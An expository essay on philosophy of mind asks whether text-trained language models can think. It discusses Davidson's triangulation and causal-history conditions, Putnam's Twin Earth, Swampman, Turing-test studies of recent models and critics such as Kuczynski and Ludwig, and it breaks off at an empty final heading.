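# Triangulation, causal history and Swampman: whether models trained on text can think

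## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Suppose that a model trained only on text, with no camera or body, prints the sentence "That's a dog". A person who said this would usually be looking at a dog and believe it was one. Philosophers disagree about whether anything similar is true of the model, and much of their disagreement goes back to ideas older than the technology. One of the strictest positions comes from Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of language and mind. He held that a thing can think only if it has the right sort of history of interaction with the world, and only if it has responded to that world together with another creature. A text-only model seems unlikely to meet either condition, although the people who wrote its training text had encountered dogs themselves.

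### Four questions about one sentence

To ask whether the model "understands" what it printed is to run at least four questions together:

1. Does the sentence mean anything?
2. Does the word "dog" in it refer to dogs?
3. Does some state inside the model represent dogs?
4. Does the model think that something is a dog?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A sign that reads "Beware of the dog" means something and is about a dog, but it has no beliefs. The mechanism behind a car's fuel gauge arguably represents how full the tank is, but the car has no beliefs about petrol. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, treats linguistic meaning, inner representation and belief separately because different evidence bears on each. To show that a state represents dogs, for instance, a researcher has to find information about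 dogs in it and show that the model uses that information. Most theories also require that the state be able to misrepresent dogs, which a mere correlation cannot do.

The question about reference arises for two words in "That's a dog". "Dog" is a general term, true of all dogs. "That" picks out one particular thing, normally something in view or already under discussion. If a person types "That's a dog" to a stranger without any context, "that" doesn't pick out any animal, but "dog" still refers to dogs. The same could be true when the model produces the sentence.

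The question about thinking concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, desires and intentions that are directed at a proposition. If one person believes that the dog is in the garden and another hopes so, they have different attitudes with the same content. The content of a thought or sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing, and a belief's content determines what would make it true. For Davidson, the questions about meaning and thinking go together. An interpreter who assigns meanings to a speaker's words also assigns beliefs to the speaker, and Davidson thought that a creature nobody could interpret as speaking, such as a dog, had no propositional attitudes. Someone who thinks the gate sign is the better comparison will treat the two questions separately and say that words can have meaning that their immediate source does not supply.

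### Twin Earth

Davidson's claim that thought requires a past belongs to a wider family of views called externalism, on which content depends partly on things outside the thinker's body. The best-known argument for externalism comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975). In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, he imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth in nearly every respect, and whose people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rain tastes like water and quenches thirst like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". But its chemical formula is not H2O but a long and complicated one, XYZ for short.

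Putnam sets the example in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam claims that Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ, even though neither man could state the difference. Speakers in 1750 already used "water" for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around them, and it was left to science to find out which samples counted as the same liquid. If someone had shown Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have called it "water" and been mistaken. "Cut the pie any way you like," Putnam wrote, "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" He meant that a speaker's psychological state does not settle what a word applies to, since two people can be in the same state while their words apply to different things.

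The philosophers Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended this conclusion about words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen water, touched it or heard anyone speak of it, so it is hard to see how he could believe anything about it. He has a belief about XYZ that plays the same part in his life.

A well-known problem with the example is that human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other cases avoid this. In one, the two planets swap aluminium and molybdenum, along with their names, and only metallurgists can tell the metals apart. Another case needs no science fiction. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each was the same. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because other people knew the difference.

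Suppose somebody carries Oscar to Twin Earth overnight. He wakes up, looks at a lake of XYZ and thinks "there's water". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains, externalists hold that he is still thinking about water and has misidentified the lake. His thoughts would gradually shift to XYZ only after long dealings with it. What a thought is about therefore depends largely on the environment in which the thinker acquired the concept. This makes externalism a claim about causal history, which matters more than the chemistry for the question about machines. A creature or system's causal history is the past dealings with things and people that gave it its present dispositions.

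The Twin Earth argument has critics. Eddy Zemach objected early on that pointing at a lake in 1750 could not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam simply stipulated that it did. Experimental philosophers who put similar cases to people got differing verdicts. Even so, externalism remains the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. In Twin Earth, both Oscars have thoughts, which differ because their pasts differ. Davidson's position is much stronger. He holds that a thing with no suitable past has no thoughts at all, which Twin Earth cannot establish without a further premise.

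### What a defender of narrow content replies

Narrow content, if it exists, is content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Two exact duplicates must share it, even if they live on different planets.

Some philosophers hold that all content is like this and that Putnam's verdict is wrong. Gabriel Segal points to concepts such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. No such substance exists, so the environment contributes nothing to the concept. Yet people reasoned with it, and their reasoning explains what they did in the laboratory. They would have made the same inferences had phlogiston been real. Segal suspects that the concept that explains a person's reasoning about water likewise has content that does not depend on the liquid's hidden nature.

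A milder reply grants Putnam his point about ordinary content and adds a second kind. When Oscar and Twin Oscar are thirsty, they both reach for the jug. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of psychology, argued in the 1980s that beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content, that the power to cause behaviour must lie inside the person, and that duplicates must therefore share some content. On his proposal, narrow content works like a function in mathematics. Feed in a context, which includes the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the concept, and out comes an ordinary content:

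narrow content of "water is wet": Earth → H2O is wet; Twin Earth → XYZ is wet

Both men have the same function from contexts to contents, but their different pasts supply it with different inputs. The function may not itself represent anything about the world, and so may not count as content. One could spell it out as a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here", but the meanings of "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on the environment. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content, which is some evidence against it, though hardly decisive.

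If there is narrow content, an exact physical copy of a thinker has it whatever the copy's history. A language model is not a physical copy of anybody, so anyone who argues that it can think would still have to show that its inner organisation is of the right kind.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson reached his own externalism by a different route, through the problem of understanding a complete stranger. Radical interpretation is working out what a speaker means and believes from scratch, by watching the speaker in the world. Suppose the stranger makes a certain sound whenever a dog trots past. An interpreter who knew what the stranger believed could infer what the sound means, and one who knew the meaning could infer the belief, but the interpreter starts with neither. If the stranger might believe anything, the sound could mean "dog", or it could mean "cat" and the stranger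 could be taking every dog for a cat. Further watching would never settle which. To work out the meanings, the interpreter must therefore assume that the stranger's beliefs about what is in plain view are mostly right. The interpreter must also assume that the stranger is mostly consistent, because someone who regularly accepted "that's a dog" and "that's no animal" together would leave no pattern for a theory of their language to fit. Davidson called these two assumptions together the principle of charity. The interpreter can still correct particular attributions and find the stranger mistaken, but only against a background of agreement.

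Davidson meant the principle of charity as more than advice to field linguists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his account of interpretation is also an account of what fixes content. In the most basic cases, a belief is about whatever in the world causes it. His argument that the needs of an interpreter limit what a thinker can think depends on the claim that no fact about meaning is hidden from every possible interpreter. Someone who rejects that claim can accept charity as a method and still reject the conclusion about minds.

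The method also depends on seeing what the speaker sees. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, German speakers say "Schnee ist weiss" while indicating fresh snow, and the interpreter takes the white snow to be what causes them to hold the sentence true. An interpreter with only a transcript would lack that evidence, and this lack is central to Davidson's doubts about computers.

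### Making a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have numerical strengths called weights. It does not handle words directly. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. During pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A formula then scores the result against the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens the score, or loss, is

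loss = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)]

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the actual token in the light of the tokens before it. Put simply, the loss is the average of minus the log probability of what really came next. If the text runs "That's a dog" and the model, having received "That's a", gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.61 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.4 it would add about 0.92, and at certainty it would add nothing. An optimisation algorithm nudges the weights so as to bring the loss down, and repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words.

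The loss formula compares the model's output with more text, not with dogs or anything else the text is about. The symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols can mean something to a system that has only other symbols to explain them, therefore seems to apply directly to such a model. But it would be a mistake to infer from this training that the model does nothing except predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A network might lower its loss by learning to represent the things the text is about. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, since the formula alone can't settle the question.

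Pretraining produces a program that continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers. Next, in preference tuning, people or automated judges compare the model's answers, and developers adjust its weights to make the preferred answers more likely. This adds a kind of feedback that plain prediction lacks, because a judge can mark an answer down for being false.

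Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. If a user writes "No, that's a wolf", the correction becomes part of the text the model continues from and may change the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. Unless someone saves the correction or uses it in later training, it has no effect after the conversation ends. So most of whatever history a model has with dogs has already happened by the time it writes a sentence about one.

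### The two conditions

Davidson's causal history condition is that a creature has thoughts about the world only if its present dispositions come from suitable past dealings with the things and people in it. His case for this relies on Swampman, an imaginary physical copy of himself that lightning forms by chance in a swamp. His triangulation condition is that a creature has thoughts only if it and a second creature have responded to the same object and to each other's responses to that object. His case for this relies on the claim that one creature alone could not fix which object its thoughts are about.

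The conditions are distinct, because a creature could meet one and fail the other. A creature that grew up on an island with fruit trees and no other animals could learn over the years which fruit to eat and where to look for it after a storm. It would have a rich history with fruit but would never have had a partner. Conversely, a copy of an adult human could come into existence next to a child. If a dog barked a second later, both might turn to look, and each might glance at the other to see how the other was reacting. They would be responding to the same dog and to each other's responses, even though the copy would have almost no past.

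The second example depends on how one reads the triangulation condition. If a current exchange is enough, the copy meets the condition. If a creature must also have learned its words from others in earlier exchanges, then triangulation is itself part of causal history, and the brand-new copy fails both conditions. Davidson's treatment of Swampman leans towards the more demanding reading, since he holds that the copy lacks a past connecting it with other people as well as with things. The creature on the island separates the two conditions on either reading, at least with respect to its past with things.

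## Davidson's machine behind the terminal

Davidson wrote two short essays about computers in 1990, decades before any program could converse on whatever subject a person chose. He imagined a machine that sits out of sight and answers typed questions in good English. He thought the person typing the questions could not find out whether the machine thinks. He also thought that a machine with the wrong past would have no thoughts, which is a different claim and much easier to dispute.

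The set-up comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both hidden, and tries to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help, while the computer is programmed to deceive the interrogator. The computer's score is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson thought the prediction was probably right, given how short the interview was. He wanted to know whether success would show anything about thought.

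Davidson agreed with much of what Turing said. He wrote that he would still consider his best friend a thinker if the friend turned out to have hatched from an egg or to be made of silicon, so it seemed fair to hide such facts from the interrogator. He also rejected the objection that Turing's game assumes behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. The game assumes only that people other than the thinker can have evidence of the thought. Anyone who denies this has as much reason to doubt that other people have minds as to doubt that a computer does.

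### One object and its answers

Davidson pointed out that even a pebble would get a score in Turing's test, since an interrogator who received no reply might think a woman was refusing to answer. The outcome also depends on tricks and on how clever the human competitor is. And a thing might think even though anybody could tell it from a person. Davidson therefore removed the competitor. In his Modified Test, the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking. He conceded that this is a worse measure of how well a computer mimics people, but it is a better way to find out what we count as thought.

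We can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any of their thoughts, because we can see that they are human. An interrogator at a terminal can't see whether the object is human, so they have to find out that it has some particular thought, which requires finding out what it means by its words.

Suppose the object's answers are grammatical, fit the questions and each other, and show an apparent knowledge of the world. Davidson accepted that this could not be an accident. Knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for the answers, and we would have no better evidence of this if an English speaker had produced them. So there is thought behind the answers, but it may not be the object's, because a hidden person might be typing them. The experimenter can rule that out by truthfully telling the interrogator that the machine runs on its own.

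A programmer who knows all about dogs could write rules linking strings of letters, so that a question containing "dog" and "how many legs" produces "four". The machine applies these rules to the shapes of the words. The interrogator is right to think that the answer means something, but the machine means nothing by it. The programmer supplied the meaning, much as a dog's owner supplies the meaning of a "Beware of the dog" sign on the gate.

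### Bringing the machine into the open

Someone at a terminal cannot tell such a machine from one that means dogs by "dog". According to *Turing's Test*, we ordinarily have two ways to learn what people mean. We can see that they are people and assume that they learned their words in the usual way, through dealings with the things the words stand for, or we can watch how their words relate to what is happening around them. An interrogator at a terminal can do neither. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little of what is outside the machine, which is nearly the opposite of the objection critics often make, that Turing's game considers only outward behaviour.

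The interrogator needs evidence that the machine's answers depend on objects and events that both can observe. This requires a three-way interaction among the machine, the interrogator and a shared world. According to Davidson, the machine must operate in the world in a certain way to mean anything, and the three-way interaction is necessary for somebody else to grasp what it means. In this essay, then, triangulation is a requirement for interpretation. Davidson argued separately that a creature without a partner would have no definite thoughts to interpret.

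The object's body now matters, because the object has to respond to many features of the world that people notice. It doesn't need human sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people by other means. But large differences in perception, size, mobility or expression would limit communication, and Davidson thought they would limit thought too. He did not say how much like a person the object must be, and preferred to treat thinking as a matter of degree, as it is with a growing child.

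Davidson modified the test a second time and let the interrogator watch the object out in the world. Suppose that, after long observation, the interrogator finds that the object uses words exactly as English speakers do, and correctly concludes that it would accept the same sentences in the same circumstances. With a person, that would be enough, because we can safely assume that someone who calls dogs "dogs" acquired the habit by encountering dogs. But a machine may have come with sensors and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" when someone asks and a dog is in range. Somebody's knowledge of dogs played a part in the machine's history, but that doesn't show that the machine knows anything about them.

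Davidson illustrated the point with creatures he called cogs, which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. In his example, a man has met cogs, which he calls "dogs", but has never seen or heard of a real dog. When a dog walks in, he says "That's a dog", as any of us would. On Davidson's view he is mistaken, because his word applies only to cogs. Nobody could discover this from his present dispositions. Davidson credited the argument to Putnam, and the case is essentially Twin Earth with animals in place of water.

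The cog example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Davidson drew. The man's word does have a meaning, and his past explains why it has that meaning and not ours. The computer has never met a dog or a cog, and Davidson concluded that there is no reason to think it means anything. He needed a general principle to reach that conclusion, and he simply stated it: "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort." In support, he pointed out that you can't remember the American Civil War if you were born long after it, however much you have heard about it, and that you don't know a person you have never had any contact with. Both claims are true, but someone born in 1990 can still believe that the war ended in 1865. The examples show that memory and acquaintance need direct contact, but not how much contact belief needs. Davidson admitted that he could not say exactly what kind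 of history each kind of thinking requires.

Davidson didn't think any of this ruled out a thinking computer. In his view, an artefact could think if it resembled a person in important physical respects and had an appropriate history. An interpreter would take longer to understand it than to understand a person, because they could not infer its past at a glance and would have to watch some of its history happen.

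### What a thinker could do without

In the companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), Davidson asked what one could take away from a person and still have a thinker. He thought a natural origin was unnecessary. A manufactured thing could think, and people who believe that God made everything don't usually conclude that their neighbours have no minds. Even being created by a lightning strike would not in itself rule out thought. On Davidson's view, Swampman has no thoughts because it has no past. He didn't require a particular material either. Silicon or even reconstituted orange juice would do if it could perform as our own materials do, although he allowed that perhaps nothing else can.

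Size and shape can be disregarded only up to a point, because no one could interpret an object whose body badly inhibited the communication of its beliefs, feelings and intentions. History is essential, since an object that thinks must have learned a great deal, and its thoughts about stars, squid or sawdust must somehow trace back causally to samples of them.

He then asked what one would have to add to the computers he knew. A chess program, he argued, plays chess only metaphorically. To play, one must want to win or at least understand winning, and that takes a general idea of winning, of rules and of games. A desire to win also competes with other desires and fades with repeated frustration. Davidson held that nothing has just one belief or desire. A computer could print that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it would not know this, because it would not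 know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He saw no difficulty in principle in adding such information. Until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, we can say that it represents a piece of information but not that it believes it.

Reading the program would not settle whether a machine thinks, because a program specifies how to operate on symbols by their form but not what the symbols stand for. Davidson explicitly denied that this shows a machine running a program can't mean anything. He compared the case to a builder who copies a person molecule by molecule. The builder might know every physical fact about the copy without knowing what it thinks, but this wouldn't show that the copy doesn't think.

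### Being unable to tell and having nothing to tell

Both essays contain the claim that someone who sees only text can't tell whether the machine means anything, and the claim that a machine without suitable connections to the world, past and present, has no thoughts. The first claim is about evidence and does not imply the second, which is about thought itself. The woman at the other terminal in Turing's game is thinking throughout, but she also sends only text. If text alone can't show that the machine means something by its words, it can't show that she does either.

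Davidson joined the two claims with a premise he put most plainly in *Representation and Interpretation*: "what we could not interpret is not thought." The word "could" means that interpretation only has to be possible. The woman qualifies because an interpreter could walk round the screen and get to know her. A machine fails only if no human interpreter could work out what it thinks, even after watching it for years and learning its whole past.

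This premise alone doesn't show that a thinking machine needs a past. An interpreter might want to know a machine's past only as a clue to its present dispositions, as a doctor asks about old illnesses to find out what is wrong now. If so, a machine whose dispositions we already knew would not need a past. But Davidson demanded a history even when his interrogator was right about the object's dispositions. He therefore also needed externalism, on which the past helps fix what the words are about, as it does for the man among the cogs. The full argument is that content depends on history, that even a fully informed interpreter would find no content in a thing without the right history, and that what nobody could interpret isn't thought.

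Davidson lets the abilities of human interpreters set a limit to thought, but there might be creatures whose senses and concerns are so unlike ours that we could never make sense of them. His answer relies on the consistency that radical interpretation requires. He argued that we identify a belief partly by its logical relations to other beliefs, so where those relations often fail there is no belief to attribute. This is a good reason to think that beliefs must form a rational pattern, but a weaker reason to think that humans must be able to find it.

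Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, accepts the claim about evidence for language models but goes no further. She says that they learn from linguistic expressions alone and lack the experience of the world that using language requires. She concludes only that it is hard to find out whether they think until people can observe them in a shared world, not that they can't think. Her position is defensible but more modest than Davidson's. If thought requires a particular sort of history, a machine without one has no thoughts, however well we can observe it.

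### The brain in the vat

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that a thinker needs some causal tie to Socrates or to water in order to think about them. But he argues that this shows only that a machine without such ties can't think about those things, and that Davidson was wrong to conclude that it can't think at all. His main example is a brain in a vat that is just like a normal living brain and receives the same immediate stimulation, but from a different source. In his view, this brain could not think about Socrates, but it could dream of a unicorn, which is a form of thinking even though no unicorn has ever affected the dreamer. He thinks it could also have the concept of a leg, because that requires only knowing what legs do, and would be as good at mathematics as the normal brain.

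Kuczynski also suggests what such a brain might be thinking. Grasping that Toonces the cat is chasing Fido the dog requires ties to those two animals, but grasping that some creature with pointed ears is chasing some creature with floppy ears requires no tie to either. If one could replace every particular thing and kind in this way, the result would be a proposition that a thinker could grasp regardless of the thinker's past.

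The best reply is to ask where the brain came from. If a surgeon took it out of an adult last week, it has past experience of legs, and its dreams draw on that experience. An ordinary dreamer has likewise seen horses and horns, or at least pictures of them. Neither is a case of thought without a history. If the brain has been in the vat from the start, it has no such past, but then Davidson would deny that it has the concept of a leg, and Kuczynski can't just assume that it does. The brain's likeness to a normal one settles the matter only for someone who already thinks that what is inside the head is enough. Appealing to knowledge of what legs do doesn't avoid the problem, because that knowledge requires a grasp of bodies, support and movement over the ground, and Davidson would ask how the brain acquired those concepts.

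Mathematics is a harder case for Davidson. The belief that seven is prime doesn't seem to go back to a sample in the way that a thought about squid does. He could answer that having beliefs about primes requires having many other beliefs, including ordinary ones about the world. But someone might agree that beliefs come in large networks and still doubt that every network must include beliefs about things like dogs and sawdust.

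Kuczynski's fallback is that if a brain without causal ties can't grasp any propositions, then intelligence must be something other than skill with propositions, because Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid. Davidson could grant much of this, because he was denying that such things have beliefs, desires and intentions, and a being might process its inputs cleverly without having any. Kuczynski is still right that Davidson can't use the cogs to get from "can't think about dogs" to "can't think". But the argument gives little support to the claim that computers can think. The vat example is persuasive because the brain is so like a thinker's brain, and a computer is not like one. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

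### Language models in Turing's game

The fluent machine that Davidson supposed for the sake of argument now exists. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments that they first circulated in 2025. An interrogator converses with a person and a model at the same time, then says which is the person. Random guessing would pick the model half the time. With suitable prompts, three models were picked at least that often. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona, was picked 73% of the time, according to the summary in *Who are you?* (2026). Davidson had wondered what Turing would say about a computer that interrogators picked more often than the real person. He supposed that Turing would have to call it a win, although one might also call it a failure to simulate a human being.

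Prompts and formats make a large difference. *Who are you?* notes that in an earlier test by the same researchers, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while real people passed in 66%. In a separate game of two-minute chats, over 1.5 million players identified their partners correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

A later test removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the judges to beat chance, because Finnish is less common in training text and colloquial Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. A sample this small can't rule out a modest advantage for the judges, and the researchers helped the model by telling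 it how long the human's answer was. Still, the result shows that models can pass in conversations much longer than five minutes.

How the judges went wrong matters more for Davidson's argument. In 23 of 178 rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in two of them. In 14 rounds they relied on signs of bodily or sensory contact with the world, which is close to the evidence Davidson wanted, and did no better than chance. He would have predicted this, because a judge who asks about the view from the window gets back a sentence and can't check it against the view. The prompt even described the model as a young adult who lived in Finland and was used to typing quickly on a phone.

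Machines seem easier to identify in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73% of the time. But an unnatural voice can expose a machine without showing anything about what its words refer to. Jones and Bergen themselves say their results raise questions about the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. For Davidson, those results establish only what he had already granted, that a machine's answers can be as good as a person's.

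### When nobody wrote the connections

Davidson suspected that a programmer who knew what the words meant had linked them by rules. No one did this for a language model, since no developer chose the weights that make "dog" go with "bark".

We can still infer from a model's fluent answers that there was thought somewhere behind them. Much of that thought belonged to the people who wrote the training text, and some to the people who judged the model's answers in preference tuning. These people take the programmer's place, but only imperfectly. The programmer intended the machine to answer "four" to a question about a dog's legs, whereas none of the writers intended a model to print "That's a dog" in a new conversation. If the writers give that sentence its meaning, they do so through the common use of the words, not by planning what the model will print.

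Davidson also supposed that the programmer had given the machine purely syntactic connections between words. On his own account, a formal description of a machine does not show that the machine means nothing. So even if pretraining on text may seem to give a model only syntactic connections, whether its learned states represent anything is a further question, and Davidson gave no argument that would answer it in advance.

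Davidson's demand for a large network of beliefs seems closer to being met than it did in 1990. A current model can say what a flight is, where Turin is and which day follows Monday. Davidson could still ask whether these are beliefs or only more sentences, and the desires are harder to find. A desire to win is supposed to weaken with repeated frustration, but a model with fixed weights that loses a hundred games of chess in separate conversations starts the next game in the same state as the first.

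The claim about evidence applies unchanged to a text-only model, but Davidson's remedy is not available. Nobody can bring such a model into the open and see whether it responds to a passing dog, because it has no way to detect one. Typing "there's a dog here" only gives the model more text, and adding a camera would make it a different kind of system.

Davidson worried that we have no basis for guessing how a computer came to have its dispositions unless somebody tells us. We do know, in outline, how a language model came to have them. It learned them, rather than having rules installed, and it learned them from sentences, many written by people who had met dogs. So the dispute is now mainly about whether this history is of the right kind. Davidson requires that a thought "somehow" trace back to samples, but he doesn't say whether it can do so through other people's sentences.

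## Two creatures and one object: the argument for triangulation

In his essays on computers, Davidson asked for a three-way interaction so that an interpreter could find out what a machine meant. In other essays he made the stronger claim that without a second creature there would be nothing to find out, because nothing would determine what a creature's thoughts were about. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001) collects these essays and defines triangulation as "the mutual and simultaneous responses of two or more creatures" to the same distant things and to one another's responses.

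Davidson said the idea was as simple as teaching a word by pointing. He thought that exchanges of this kind, when fully developed, give words their content, whereas we usually suppose that the learner picks up a meaning the word already has.

### A child learns "table"

When a babbling child happens to say something like "table" near a table, an adult rewards it. After enough repetitions, the child says "table" when it sees one. For this to work, the child must treat a new table as similar to the earlier ones, much as a dog that salivates at one ring of a bell salivates at the next. Davidson admitted that this was amateur psychology, but he needed only the claim that people generalise in one way rather than another, and in much the same way as each other.

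It seems obvious that the child is responding to tables. But a table is only one link in a chain of causes:

someone builds a table → the table reflects light → the light reaches the child's eyes → nerves fire → the child says "table"

Davidson thought the links in the causal chain nearest the child were better candidates for the stimulus than the table. If someone made the child's nerves fire in the right pattern with no table in the room, the child would still say "table", but a table in the dark would not prompt the word. Likewise, a dog that has learned to respond to a bell would respond just as well to the same vibration of the air without the bell. The problem of distance is to explain what makes the response a response to the table and not to something nearer or farther away.

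Davidson's answer depends on the adult, who groups tables together without effort and hears the child's various attempts at "table" as the same word. The child finds tables similar too. People don't naturally group patterns of light or nerve activity in this way. They can do it only by describing them as the patterns that tables produce, which Davidson called cheating. If we draw one line from the child towards the cause of its response, and another from the adult towards the cause of theirs, the lines meet at the table, and this shared cause is what the child is responding to.

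Davidson argued that if the child had never had a partner, there would be no answer to the question of what the child is responding to. He insisted that he was not asking how we could check. "The solipsist's world can be any size," he wrote, meaning that nothing about a creature considered alone determines whether the objects of its responses are out in the room or on its skin.

But two creatures' reactions may have more than one common cause. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of two people watching television on a couch. The common causes of their reactions include the light in front of the screen, the screen itself, the signal in the cable box, and so on back to the Big Bang. If we take their thoughts to be about the nearest common cause, they are thinking about the light, which is wrong if they are discussing the news.

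Davidson can rule out some of these candidates by relying on similarity. Whoever built the table is also a common cause of what the child and the adult say, but neither of them groups tables by their makers. This is a fair reply, but it makes the meeting of the lines less important. Tables are picked out mainly because the adult already groups things as tables, and we can then ask what makes the adult's responses about tables. Davidson could accept that the adult in the example already thinks, because he was looking for something that thought requires and never claimed to build thought out of conditioned responses.

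### Which aspect of the table?

Even if we agree that the child is responding to the table, the table is also a piece of furniture, a brown wooden thing, a flat surface on legs and the place where the family eats. We still have to say which of these determines the content of the response. Davidson called this an ambiguity of width, because it concerns how much of the total cause matters to content. Later writers call it the aspect problem.

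We can try to find out what the child is responding to by comparing occasions. If the child says "table" to a white plastic table and not to a brown wardrobe, it can't be responding to colour or material. We can use a stool to test whether it is responding to any flat surface on legs. But however many comparisons we make, the things the child has called "table" will still have endless properties in common.

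Davidson answered briefly that the relevant aspect is the one that typically causes similar responses, and that the responses count as similar because other people find them similar. He also held that creatures can share responses without having thoughts. Fish in a school react almost instantly to each other's movements. Some monkeys have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions. Other monkeys respond appropriately to each call by climbing, running or hiding, sometimes perhaps without having seen the predator. Davidson described this behaviour as complex and purposeful, but did not think it showed belief.

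Davidson thinks the two creatures also need language. A monkey's eagle call could just as well mean "there's an eagle", "danger above" or "hide", and nothing the monkeys do requires us to choose between these meanings. People can say which they mean, ask whether a desk counts as a table, or point out that a table with a broken leg is still a table. According to Davidson, only partners who can communicate whole propositions can use their shared situation to make judgements about the world.

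His standard for language was quite demanding. A system of names and simple predicates has a finite number of sentences, and one could interpret each as a whole without matching its parts to objects. Adding "and" and "not" makes the number infinite, but one still doesn't have to break the simplest sentences into parts. He thought a language matches the sophistication of thought only when it has words like "some" and "all", because without them there is no positive evidence that the speaker is attributing properties to things. He didn't insist on exactly this boundary, and he didn't require the partners to speak the same language. If the world had only two speakers, one of Sherpa and one of English, they could still understand each other.

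Two of Davidson's former students, Verheggen and Myers, defend the argument at book length in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016). Verheggen, who wrote the part on thought and language, makes the aspect problem central. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020), she calls what fish and monkeys do primitive triangulation, which can place the cause of a response out in the world but can't select an aspect of that cause. She argues that the surroundings alone can't select one either, so the thinker must help by treating some causes as the same and others as different.

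This contribution has to be open to mistakes. If whatever seemed the same to the creature were the same, there would be no difference between applying "table" correctly and incorrectly. The creature therefore needs some idea of objectivity, meaning that how things are doesn't depend on how it takes them to be. Verheggen thinks two speakers can get this idea because they can disagree about something in front of them and settle it without just taking one person's word for it. On her view, the same conversations give their words meaning and give the speakers the idea of being wrong. She admits that Davidson never explicitly joined the two tasks in this way. Her claim is stronger than his because it gives the idea of error a role in fixing content.

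### Being wrong and knowing it

Davidson's argument about error in *Rational Animals* (1982) is that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language.

For the first step, Davidson imagined believing there was a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. He could be startled by this without thinking about his own beliefs. To be surprised, he would have to notice that he now believed something different, and so recognise that his earlier belief was false. He thought nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has made a mistake in a sense, but it can't think that it has, so we don't say it believed the lamp was the sun.

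The second step is the claim that communication is enough to give a creature the idea that a belief might be false. To disagree about whether there is a coin in a pocket, two people must have the same pocket in mind and understand that at least one of them is wrong. In later essays, Davidson described how the idea might get started. Each of two creatures learns to associate the other's reactions with things in the world. When one calls out, the other expects an eagle, but occasionally there is no eagle. The creatures could then begin to distinguish a reaction from what is really there. Davidson did not define truth as agreement, since both creatures can be wrong.

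But Davidson also needed to show that communication is the *only* source of the idea. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, adding that he had no idea how else a creature could arrive at it. He offered an analogy instead of a proof. If he were bolted to the earth, he could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. He would need a second position to work out the distance, and another person's point of view, shared through language, provides one.

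His claims therefore have different degrees of support:

| Claim | What Davidson offered for it |
|---|---|
| A second creature responding to the same things is necessary for thought about anything in particular | The arguments from distance and aspect |
| Such responses are not sufficient for thought | Fish and monkeys, to which he attributed no beliefs |
| The idea of being wrong is necessary for belief | The case of the coin, which he did not regard as a proof |
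| Communication in language is sufficient for the idea of being wrong | Speakers must share a subject in order to disagree |
| Communication in language is necessary for that idea | An analogy, and no known alternative |

The lack of a known alternative is weak support, because there are plausible alternatives. Ludwig mentions someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble and goes back over it to find the mistake. Even in Davidson's own example, the man with the empty pocket can be surprised without anyone else's involvement. Davidson could answer that both people learned to think around other people long ago. That is true of every adult we know, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have learned any other way.

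### Triangulating alone

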